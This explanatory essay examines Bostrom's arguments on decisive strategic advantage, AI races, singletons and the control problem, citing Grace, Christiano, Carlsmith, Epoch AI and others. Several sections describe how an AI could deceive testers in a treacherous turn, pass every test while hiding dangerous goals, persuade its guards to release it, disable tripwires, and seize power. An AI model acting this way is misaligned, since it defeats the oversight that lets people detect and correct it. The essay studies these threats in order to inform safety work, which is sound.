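Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a later post for the same online reading group, summarises the chapter. The inference has four steps.

1. The takeoff is short compared with the time that separates the leading project from the next one.
2. The leader therefore becomes superintelligent while its rivals are still far behind, and gains an advantage they cannot resist.
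3. The leader uses this advantage to stop anyone from catching up.
4. The result is a singleton.

To judge how far apart projects might be, Bostrom looked at earlier technology races, in which the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite just under four months after the Soviet Union. With a lag like that, a takeoff lasting days would almost certainly be over before a rival began its own, while one lasting decades would not. If the takeoff lasted months or years, either could happen. Bostrom argued that a second project might then start before the first had finished and still end up far behind, because progress would be accelerating.

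Other factors could widen or narrow the gap between the leading project and its rivals. Ideas can leak to rivals, and a government might regulate the leading project or confiscate its gains. Bostrom expected that governments which foresaw an intelligence explosion would want to monitor the main projects or take them over. Large projects would be easy to find, but if most of the necessary knowledge were public, a small team that had worked in secret from the outset might work out the rest.

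A project with an advantage over its rivals might not use it to take over the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether an American attack would have succeeded, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and industry to Germany a few years before.

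Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might try to seize power where a government would hold back. Governments are averse to risk. A member of the group imagined a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. Few governments would take it, but an AI that wanted as many resources as possible might. People also have moral objections to conquest, which an AI might lack. Human conspirators have to worry that their allies will turn on them, whereas an AI could work with copies of itself that had the same goal. These reasons apply only to certain kinds of AI. A machine with modest goals, or with reliable rules against seizing power, would have no more reason to take the gamble than a cautious government.

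### A rival four months behind

The worked example of a system that does all its own research, starting from an intelligence of 1, can show how much a lead might matter. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path four months later, and neither project copies or hinders the other. As before, R is recalcitrance, I is intelligence and k is one year.

| Assumption about recalcitrance | Rival's level when the leader reaches 10 | Leader's advantage | Rival's level when the leader reaches 100 | Leader's advantage |
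|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rises with intelligence (R = kI) | 9.7 | 1.03 times | 99.7 | 1.003 times |
| It stays constant (R = k) | 7.2 | 1.4 times | 72 | 1.4 times |
| It falls as intelligence rises (R = k/I) | 2.3 | 4.3 times | 2.9 | 34 times |

If recalcitrance stays constant, the leader remains 1.4 times as capable as its rival however long the race lasts. If recalcitrance falls, the advantage keeps growing, and even with a lead of one month, the leader would be about nine times as capable as its rival when its own capability reached 100. The kind of growth matters more than the length of the lead, so the conclusion that one project would end up in charge depends heavily on the assumption of an accelerating takeoff.

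Even in the most extreme case, the rival reaches 100 four months after the leader. The leader must use its advantage before then, or it may lose much of that advantage as both systems approach physical limits. If it needs a year to build factories and weapons, even an enormous lead in intelligence could run out before they are ready. The example also leaves out theft, which would help the rival, and the money and staff that a leader might attract. Nobody knows how to convert a number on this scale into military power.

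### How large an advantage would have to be

Christiano contributed a short dissent to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through one country or alliance during a war. A small group with an invention usually sells or leases it, because it is more useful on a large scale. If the group keeps the invention secret, the rest of the world will usually do more research and overtake the group. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

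AI companies have since grown much larger, which makes this obstacle smaller. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase.

One reader objected that a project would not have to produce more than everyone else if it could steal, or if it dominated one well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He thought a government was much more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with robbing the world. But he agreed that a very fast rise in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most people. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

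Other readers brought up the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Epidemics, hostages and large numbers of local allies helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, replied some years afterwards that an AI would have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a world war and somehow be in charge when the fighting stopped. The conquests show that a small group can win without outproducing its opponents. But they are poor evidence about a lead of a few months, because the Spanish lead in weapons had built up over many centuries.

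Grace raised a different objection, that AI systems could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. A company might sell versions of its AI to organisations all over the world, which would use them for their own purposes. She compared this with the invention of writing. Someone who invented it alone might have hoped to seize power by keeping it secret, but trying to do so would probably have been a mistake.

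### When caution costs the lead

A race can be dangerous even before anyone wins it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report released a year before the book, modelled teams that could get ahead by skimping on safety. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams do not care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if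 e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

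s = μ/(en)

and the probability of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. More teams and more enmity increase the danger, while a larger μ reduces it, because skill then counts for more in the race and recklessness for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

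| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

They were surprised to find that the risk in the model is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a strong rival close behind will take fewer precautions. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, if μ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because it is very unlikely that all five are weak enough to gamble.

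When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and halving the enmity raises it to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging teams and steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little benefit.

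The percentages are not forecasts. The model leaves out governments and early accidents that teams could learn from, and it assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although in practice some of it also makes a system more useful. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful. Their model can show why that belief might make a race dangerous, but it gives no evidence that the belief is true.

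### Who has led since 2023

No AI developer has had a long lead recently. The July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, reported how long each model had held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts this as the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. The new leaders held the top position for a median of about seven weeks.

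A company can keep its lead when the leading model changes. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months between January and late May 2026, counting an open model as caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their most capable systems.

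This record does not refute Bostrom, whose claim is about what happens after machines reach human level and do most of the work of improving themselves. Before then, as Grace noted, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so its competitors are probably improving at a similar rate. It would also be hard to tell from benchmarks early in a race how it will end. In the worked example, constant and falling recalcitrance lead to very different outcomes, but four months after the leader starts, when the rival is just starting, the leader is 1.4 times as capable if recalcitrance is constant and 1.5 times if it is falling.

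The record is better evidence about how long a lead will be when that stage begins. Unless something changes, several companies will probably reach it within weeks or months of one another. For the leader to leave the others behind, the takeoff would then have to last only weeks or months, or speed up sharply towards its end. Chan and colleagues found that training a leading model can take three months or more, which makes it harder to pull ahead because a lead of a few weeks is shorter than one training run. But a company could build a longer lead in secret by keeping its best system for its own research, and Epoch AI's index would not show it.

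### From projects to countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea of a decisive advantage to the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

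Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might locate that country's submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage its missiles. The Gulf War is weak evidence that such a lead would overcome nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none.

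The comparison also works better for a lead of years than for a lead of months. If ten years bring a century's worth of progress, two or three years bring the 20 to 30 years of progress that separated the two armies. Four months bring only a little more than three years of progress. Aschenbrenner did say that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there was a rapid intelligence explosion. His argument about countries therefore depends on the speed of takeoff, much as Bostrom's argument about projects does.

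Aschenbrenner also thought that an American lead would make AI safer. If China were two months behind, the United States would not dare to slow down, but with a two-year lead it could spend six months on extra safety work at a critical point. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, leaders also take more precautions when they are further ahead. But enmity matters as much as the lead in that model, and a country that openly sought military dominance would probably increase enmity. Aschenbrenner considered an early treaty fanciful, since either side could gain too much by breaking it. He wanted the United States to make its victory certain, then offer to share the benefits with China and not interfere in its affairs in return for limits on dangerous AI.

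Public models do not show a two-year American lead over China. By Epoch AI's scores, Qwen3.7-Max, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in May 2026, was roughly level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro from six months earlier. Aschenbrenner had warned that China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing algorithms from poorly protected American companies.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assessed this kind of plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that works on preventing AI catastrophes. They thought that the US government was likely to pursue some version of it but that doing so would be too dangerous. They listed seven ways in which it could fail:

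- China overtakes the United States.
- Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
- A rival threatens war or sabotages the project before it can succeed.
- Progress stops because of limits in hardware or software.
- The developers lose control of the AI.
- Superintelligence gives no decisive advantage, for example because it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation.
- The project's leaders seize power, or fear of such abuses stops the government from using the AI at all.

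Barnett and Scher gave no probabilities, but a plan with this many separate requirements can easily fail even if each one looks achievable. If each of the seven failures had a 10 per cent chance of happening and they were independent, the plan would succeed only 48 per cent of the time. Barnett and Scher expect the rush to superintelligence to end in loss of control by default. Readers who are more optimistic about this will judge the plan less harshly, but Barnett and Scher's warnings about war and the abuse of power do not depend on that expectation.

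They would prefer governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually to use it. They rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low under a halt. Under an American project, they rate the risk of misuse as low but the risks of war and loss of control as high. They rate the risk of a permanent bad regime as high under an American project and still medium under a halt, and they acknowledge that central control over the world's computing power could itself help an authoritarian government.

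### Takeover by people

Bostrom distinguished the group that works on an AI from the group that controls it, which could be much smaller. A president, a general or the head of a company might use an obedient AI to take power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or rebel. Aschenbrenner warned that robots programmed to obey perfectly would remove this restraint and could make a dictatorship permanent.

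Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. They were concerned about three developments. Leaders might replace people in the army and government with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that many institutions later adopt. A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup. The report's proposed remedies include AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems.

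A takeover by people who already hold office may require a smaller lead than the one Bostrom had in mind, because they need an advantage over their own citizens and institutions, not over the whole world. They could build up that advantage during a slow takeoff. Making AI do exactly what its owners intend would not prevent such a takeover and could make it easier.

### For and against a singleton

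Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, despite the danger of a takeover by a dictator or an uncontrolled machine. Independent powers can all want to avoid an arms race and still end up in one, because none of them trusts the others to stop. A singleton could prevent this. It could also stop a race to colonise space, in which competitors would, according to a model by Hanson, use up resources that everyone might have shared. It could redirect evolutionary competition if that competition favoured beings whose lives were not worth living. A singleton that countries set up before anyone gained a decisive technology might share the benefits more fairly than the winner of a race would.

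Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that the whole world would depend on a single decision-maker. A country with ruinous policies may lose people to its neighbours, copy their reforms or fall behind them, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours. With good enough surveillance or mind-control technology, it might also prevent any successful challenge from within and so last indefinitely. An attempt to create a singleton by force could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent, though Bostrom notes that trying to stop one from forming can also be dangerous.

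He suggests that a good singleton could reduce these risks by keeping many different societies within it. This helps only if the singleton stays good, since nobody outside could correct it. Aschenbrenner prefers freedom to any fixed set of values for a similar reason. He does not know which values are right, so he wants to rely on experiment, competition and the correction of mistakes. But he also hopes that one alliance will gain complete military dominance, and he would have to trust that alliance to keep the competition going.

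Countries can coordinate without forming a singleton, by agreeing to restrict one technology while remaining independent in most other respects. A world of several competing powers would still have dangers, though. Enforcing such an agreement on AI would require detecting cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead. Inspectors might have time to notice and governments to respond if a takeoff lasted years, but if it lasted days, a single undetected project could defeat the agreement.

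## Limiting what an AI can do and choosing what it wants

A slow takeoff or a treaty would give people more time, but whoever builds a superintelligent machine would still have to make it do what they intend. Bostrom calls this the control problem and discusses it mainly in the ninth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He divides the possible ways of preventing harm into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do.

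### Two agency problems

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person relies on another who has different interests and knows things the first does not. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find him a house. The buyer can't easily tell how many houses she visited or how hard she bargained, and she doesn't have to live in the one he ends up with.

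Bostrom identifies two principal-agent problems in an AI project. The sponsor, perhaps a government, has to make sure the developers carry out its wishes, and the developers have to make sure the AI carries out theirs. Sponsors can use familiar remedies such as audits or performance-based pay. These remedies become less reliable for developers managing an AI as it grows more capable than the people who check its work. Bostrom therefore thinks developers must have a solution in place before the AI becomes superintelligent.

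This scheme leaves out everyone who is neither a sponsor nor a developer, including the potential victims of a coup. A political scientist in the online reading group on the book complained that other members kept writing "we", as if all developers were alike and meant well. He pointed out that governments compete, and that even security agencies of the same country keep secrets from one another.

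### Why good behaviour under test may prove little

An AI that behaves well in a closed test environment could still be dangerous once released. Bostrom illustrates this with a story in the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians by mistake, but such accidents become rarer as the systems become more intelligent. People conclude, from good data, that a smarter AI is a safer one. A research group then tests a far more general AI in isolation. It is cooperative, and becomes more so with each improvement, so the group releases it, with disastrous results.

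The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for an AI's sudden switch from cooperation to attack once it is strong enough to win. The AI's earlier cooperation was real, but it ends when a different strategy starts to serve the AI better.

Suppose developers put the chance that their AI has dangerous goals at 20 per cent, and a safe AI always passes their test. If a dangerous AI fails half the time, a single pass lowers the probability that its goals are dangerous to about 11 per cent, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.02 per cent. But if a dangerous AI recognises every test and always passes, the probability is still 20 per cent after a thousand passes.

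The AI need not care about its own survival. If it expects that the developers would shut it down and then build a successor with a similar goal, it might deliberately malfunction in a way that teaches them a false but reassuring lesson, so that they trust the successor more. In another of Bostrom's versions, the AI plans no deception at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Once it is intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, it may hide this idea until nobody can stop it.

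Some critics doubted that people would ever lose the ability to correct a machine or switch it off. Grace quotes two of them in *Superintelligence 13*, another of her posts for the reading group. Kelly wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and that if one did, engineers would change its algorithms. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book favourably, thought that Bostrom had neglected ways of unplugging the machine, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

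Kelly's evidence is that weak systems have behaved well, and the treacherous turn is a reason not to extrapolate from that. Clegg's plan works if people notice the danger in time and are willing to accept the consequences of acting on it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an FHI paper that preceded the book, warned that an AI could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off.

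Still, to carry out a treacherous turn, an AI must have a goal that reaches beyond its current task, know when people are testing it, and conceal its intentions well as soon as it forms them. If developers meet weaker versions of the danger first, as Garfinkel expected, they should catch some systems that are bad at deception. But if they retrain such a system and it seems to stop deceiving them, they will have to find out whether they removed the deception or taught the system to hide it better.

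The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more basic problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). If safety depends on an AI turning down a real opportunity to take control, developers can directly test whether it would only by giving it that opportunity, even if the AI has never deceived anyone.

### Four ways to limit an AI

Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. To compare how they apply to the same harmless request, suppose a developer asks an AI to find a treatment for pancreatic cancer.

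Boxing limits the AI's contact with the outside world. Physical boxing takes away robotic arms and other equipment. It might also require a metal cage to block radio signals, which an AI could perhaps produce with its own circuits. Informational boxing restricts what the AI can read and write, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. A boxed AI could still study files on tumours and send out the formula of a drug, which people would then make and test.

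The people guarding a boxed AI are the weak point. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to persuade or trick them into releasing it. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, quotes him as saying that "Human beings are not secure systems". The FHI paper on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) reports that Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five experiments. The other players won $10 if they refused to let him out, but he persuaded three of them to release him. Five games for small stakes are weak evidence of how trained guards would behave, though a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

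Restricting an AI to very short answers gives only limited protection, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one drug from a list of a million. A tightly boxed AI could therefore be useful, but the developers would still be giving patients a drug that the AI chose for reasons they might not understand.

Incentive methods leave the AI's abilities alone and try to make cooperation the better choice. Bostrom's most detailed example uses cryptographic tokens, strings of numbers that the AI wants above all else. The developers create them in advance, hand them over one at a time for good work, and destroy them if the AI tries to take them. The first token gives the AI 99 per cent of its maximum possible satisfaction, the second gives it 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on, which leaves it little reason to plan for the distant future. Suppose each token carries a 1 per cent risk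 of loss if the AI cooperates, and rebelling raises the risk for the next token to 2 per cent. The AI can then expect 99 per cent of its maximum satisfaction if it always cooperates, but at most 98.02 per cent (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01) if it rebels, even if the rebellion secures every later token.

In the cancer project, the AI would earn a token when the researchers approved its treatment. But they might approve a drug that shrinks tumours during the trial and damages the heart ten years later, and Bostrom doubts that people could always tell whether an AI's results were good for them. The AI might also take dangerous precautions to protect its supply of tokens in case the people in charge of them fell ill, made mistakes or lost power. A stranger incentive in the same chapter relies on an AI that suspects it is in a simulation and behaves well to please whoever is running it.

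Stunting makes the AI itself weaker, for example by giving it slow hardware, little memory or data on only one subject. Bostrom's example is the chemistry of peptides, short chains of amino acids, and a developer looking for a cancer drug might well choose that subject. An AI that is too weak will be ordinary software and may find nothing, while one that is too strong may overcome its limits, and developers would have trouble finding a safe level in between. Data that look harmless can also reveal a lot. From a request for a cancer drug alone, a superintelligence might work out that its makers have bodies, fall ill and can manufacture molecules to order.

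Tripwires shut the project down at signs of trouble. They can respond to behaviour (an attempt to send a radio signal), abilities (unexpectedly fast progress in some skill) or content (a change in how the AI represents its goals). The developers of the cancer drug might stop the AI if it suddenly became an expert programmer. Elektor's *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?* points out that they would have to anticipate every kind of suspicious behaviour, and that a superintelligence might discover the tripwires and disable them. Bostrom also worries that developers whose work keeps stopping may lose patience and ignore the alarms. The pressure to do so would be strong if sick people were waiting for the drug.

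Developers could also leave a forbidden prize within the AI's reach to see whether it takes it. The FHI paper rated such traps important early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence. It gave the example of the apple in the Garden of Eden, which it called a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve were dumb.

### Why limits only buy time

In chapter 12, Bostrom describes capability control as a short-term measure, after which people will have to choose the AI's motives. He was even more pessimistic in the press. According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said that nobody could expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time", but that limits could help early in development.

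Part of the reason is that a useful AI must affect the world somehow, and any way it can help is also a way it can do harm. Another is that, as Grace observes, a less careful project could overtake one that uses boxing, stunting or tripwires. She observes that these methods mostly delay a superintelligence, and compares them to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find a solution but is not itself one. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith adds that a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks, so its developers cannot also have kept it weak at some of them.

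The FHI paper on oracles went further and predicted only minor gains from more research on capability control, since people probably already had a good idea of how to do it. This now looks hasty. Grace suggested that an AI under control might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one that shared people's goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Carlsmith gives this possibility much more weight than Bostrom did. He wants to use AI systems too weak to overpower humanity but strong enough to speed up safety research, and he considers this one of the most promising ways forward. A temporary limit could then be enough if the takeoff leaves time for the research, but a takeoff of only weeks may leave little time for weaker systems to help with stronger ones.

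### Four ways to choose what an AI wants

Direct specification means writing the desired rules or goals into the machine. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Danaher imagines a robot that follows this law by putting everybody into an artificial coma. The cancer project could fail in the same way, because an AI with the goal of minimising deaths from pancreatic cancer could make sure that people died of something else first. The developer could add a rule against this, but would then need to think of the next loophole. Human laws have loopholes too, but the judges who apply them share most of the lawmakers' background assumptions.

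Such examples show that quick attempts to write down human values fail, but they are weaker evidence that a thousand researchers would fail after ten years of work.

Domesticity means giving the AI modest goals. Bostrom thought it extremely difficult to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, but perhaps feasible to do so for one narrow situation. A domestic AI would want only to answer the question about cancer, using the computers it already had. The FHI paper gives a good argument for this approach. Groups with opposing values would disagree about what an independent AI should do, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

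It is hard to get the AI to share people's idea of a small effect. An AI might take over more computers to make sure its answer is right, much like Bostrom's paperclip maker. A successful cancer treatment changes many lives, so the AI must also identify which large effects people want.

Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for finding the right goals and leaves the AI to work out what they are. For example, the AI could aim to do whatever people would want it to do if they thought about the matter for a long time. The developer of the cancer drug would not have to decide how much nausea a patient should accept for an extra month of life, because the AI would work out what patients and doctors would conclude after careful thought. The AI, as the most capable thinker, would then answer the hardest questions. But a slight mistake in the procedure could be disastrous if the AI was too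 powerful to correct, and people might still disagree however long they thought.

Augmentation starts with a mind that already has good motives and makes it more intelligent. The developer might copy the brain of a devoted cancer specialist into software and run it at a thousand times its normal speed. She would know without being told that killing the patients is not a cure. This method depends on a route to superintelligence that starts from human minds, and it would magnify any flaws in the person's character. The process might also change the person's motives. Danaher suggests that an enhanced human might decide that humanity should die out.

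Bostrom looked for a combination of methods to suit the circumstances rather than a single best one. For example, an oracle could be locked in a box and also have no desire to leave it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar replied in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI. But if a solution is likely only because enough people are working on the problem, Agar's optimism does not justify stopping that work.

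### Getting values into the machine

Even if developers knew which values they wanted an AI to have, they would still have to make it pursue them. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem, and it is hard partly because of timing. An early AI may be unable to represent something as complicated as human happiness, while a superintelligent one may understand it but resist attempts to change the goals it already has.

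Grace lists Bostrom's first five options in *Superintelligence 20*. Programmers could write the values out in code, which has all the problems of direct specification. They could breed generations of programs and keep those that seemed to have good values, but a program can pass the selection test without having those values. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a reward signal, but it may care about the signal rather than what the signal stands for. They could imitate the way children acquire values from experience, if they understood the human mechanism well enough to copy it. Or they could start the AI with simple temporary goals and replace them once it had learned the concepts needed to express the real ones. Bostrom calls this motivational scaffolding, and it works only if the programmers replace the goals before the AI can prevent it.

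Value learning, which he discusses next, makes the AI uncertain about what is valuable and lets it learn from evidence. Grace's *Superintelligence 21* names a paper by Dewey, one of FHI's early AI safety researchers, as the main work on the subject in the field. The AI gives each possible action a score:

Expected value = Σ P(w) × P(v | w) × v(w)

Here w is a world the action might bring about, and P(w) is the probability that it will. Each v is a possible standard of value, P(v | w) is the probability that this standard is correct if w is the actual world, and v(w) is how good w is by that standard. For each action, the AI multiplies P(w), P(v | w) and v(w) for every combination of world and standard and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

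Suppose the AI has found two drugs for pancreatic cancer. The stronger one prolongs life more but makes patients very ill. The AI estimates a 60 per cent chance that patients care most about living longer and a 40 per cent chance that they care most about comfort.

| Drug | Value if patients care most about living longer | Value if they care most about comfort | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
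| Stronger drug | 12 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Milder drug | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

If the AI had to decide immediately, it would choose the stronger drug. If it could first ask the patients and get a reliable answer, it would choose the right drug in either case, raising the expected value to 10 (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7). The AI therefore has its own reason to find out what people want. It loses that reason once it is certain, so it would stop asking even if it were wrong.

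Grace uses the example of an owner who says "friendly" whenever the AI does something good. A reinforcement learner might try to make the owner say the word as often as possible, by trickery if necessary. A value learner would treat the word only as a clue to what is good, and tricking the owner would make that clue less reliable. One member of the reading group objected that the word and the good action always occur together in the training examples, so the AI could just as easily learn to make the owner say the word. Grace replied that an AI should avoid this mistake if it treated the word as evidence of something else from the start. Her reply seems right, but it requires someone to build the correct starting assumptions into the AI, which is a large part of the original problem.

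Somebody also has to define what the AI is trying to learn. One of Christiano's proposals was to model a particular person mathematically, give this virtual person enormous computing power and time to think, and use the values the person would then report. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal was for the AI to adopt whatever superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would value. Neither proposal gives programmers much practical guidance.

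Christiano also suggested building AI without final goals. An approval-directed AI would estimate how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the highest-rated one. In the cancer project, it would run the experiments that a thoughtful specialist would endorse. It might miss a treatment whose merits no human could recognise, but it would have less reason to pursue long-term plans that the overseer knows nothing about.

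The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the whole problem was much easier than Bostrom did. He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would need to understand well what they consider moral, and he saw no reason why making it follow that morality should then be technically difficult. He suggested that developers could choose a group of admirable people and instruct the AI to do nothing that most of them would seriously disapprove of. These people would have to be dead so that the AI could not manipulate their preferences. Readers objected that the AI might rewrite the dead people's biographies instead, and that it would face moral questions they had never considered.

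Davis was largely right about understanding. Language models can discuss moral questions in detail although they are not superintelligent, so developers can refer to human values without waiting for a superintelligence. This removes much of the timing problem as Bostrom described it. But a system can understand what people value without caring about it, which was the point of the orthogonality thesis, and a fluent answer about ethics is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.

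### How well the division holds up

Some methods fit both of Bostrom's categories. Danaher found it confusing that Bostrom counts incentive methods as capability control. The token scheme, for example, works only if the AI already wants tokens, so the developers must have chosen its motives first. The FHI paper on oracles had put methods for catching misbehaviour in a third class, "checks and balances", and noted that they also affect motivation because the AI would not want to get caught.

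Carlsmith distinguishes the two approaches more clearly. In his account, an AI goes rogue when its best way of going rogue looks better to it than its best way of cooperating. Developers can change what the AI cares about, which he calls motivation control. They can also use option control, which leaves its motives alone and makes rebellion harder or cooperation more rewarding. Making the AI want tokens is motivation control on this account, and paying them out is option control.

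The division also assumes that the AI is an agent, with goals and a separate ability to work out how to achieve them. One member of the reading group pointed out that a system could have great cognitive abilities without being an agent. A program that predicts how well a molecule will bind to a tumour has nothing worth calling a goal. Drexler later based an alternative to Bostrom's unified agent on systems more like this program.

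Language models raise a harder problem because they can act as agents but nobody writes a final goal into them. They first learn to predict human text, and developers then train them on feedback about their answers. The same training shapes both their abilities and their tendencies, and the tendencies may not form a single goal. *Superintelligence* came out before such systems existed and offers little guidance on them. The FHI paper on oracles is more relevant. It notes that teaching an AI to be safe through reinforcement learning is easier than writing out a suitable goal, but that it is harder to verify that the teaching has worked.

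Bostrom's division between limiting what an AI can do and choosing what it wants can still hold if it separates two questions rather than two parts of a machine. A surgeon's skill and intentions are both in her brain, but a hospital can still ask separately whether she is able to operate and whether she means well. The idea that the AI must have exactly the right final goal is harder to defend. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, developers do not need to reproduce human values in full. But those situations include rare chances for the AI to take control, where testing helps least.

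### From the book to current practice

Value learning soon moved closer to ordinary AI research. By January 2017, Bostrom (2017) was calling the task "scalable control", control that keeps working as systems become more capable. His slides listed research on inferring goals from behaviour, on AI systems that imitate people or seek their approval, and on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes uncertainty about goals a basic principle of design. He proposes machines that start out unsure of what people prefer and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about those preferences.

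AI companies now publish the values they train for. OpenAI's Model Spec explains whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict and which rules nobody may override. The 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement and character, with a few absolute prohibitions. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to put support for human oversight above its other ethical views for now, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

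The companies use both documents to guide training. The documents resemble direct specification in that people write down what they want in plain language, but the text does not become the model's final goal. The model can understand the text only because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In Bostrom's terms, the process mixes explicit rules, reinforcement learning and something like the way children pick up values. The documents are good evidence of the companies' intentions but much weaker evidence of what their models would do under pressure.

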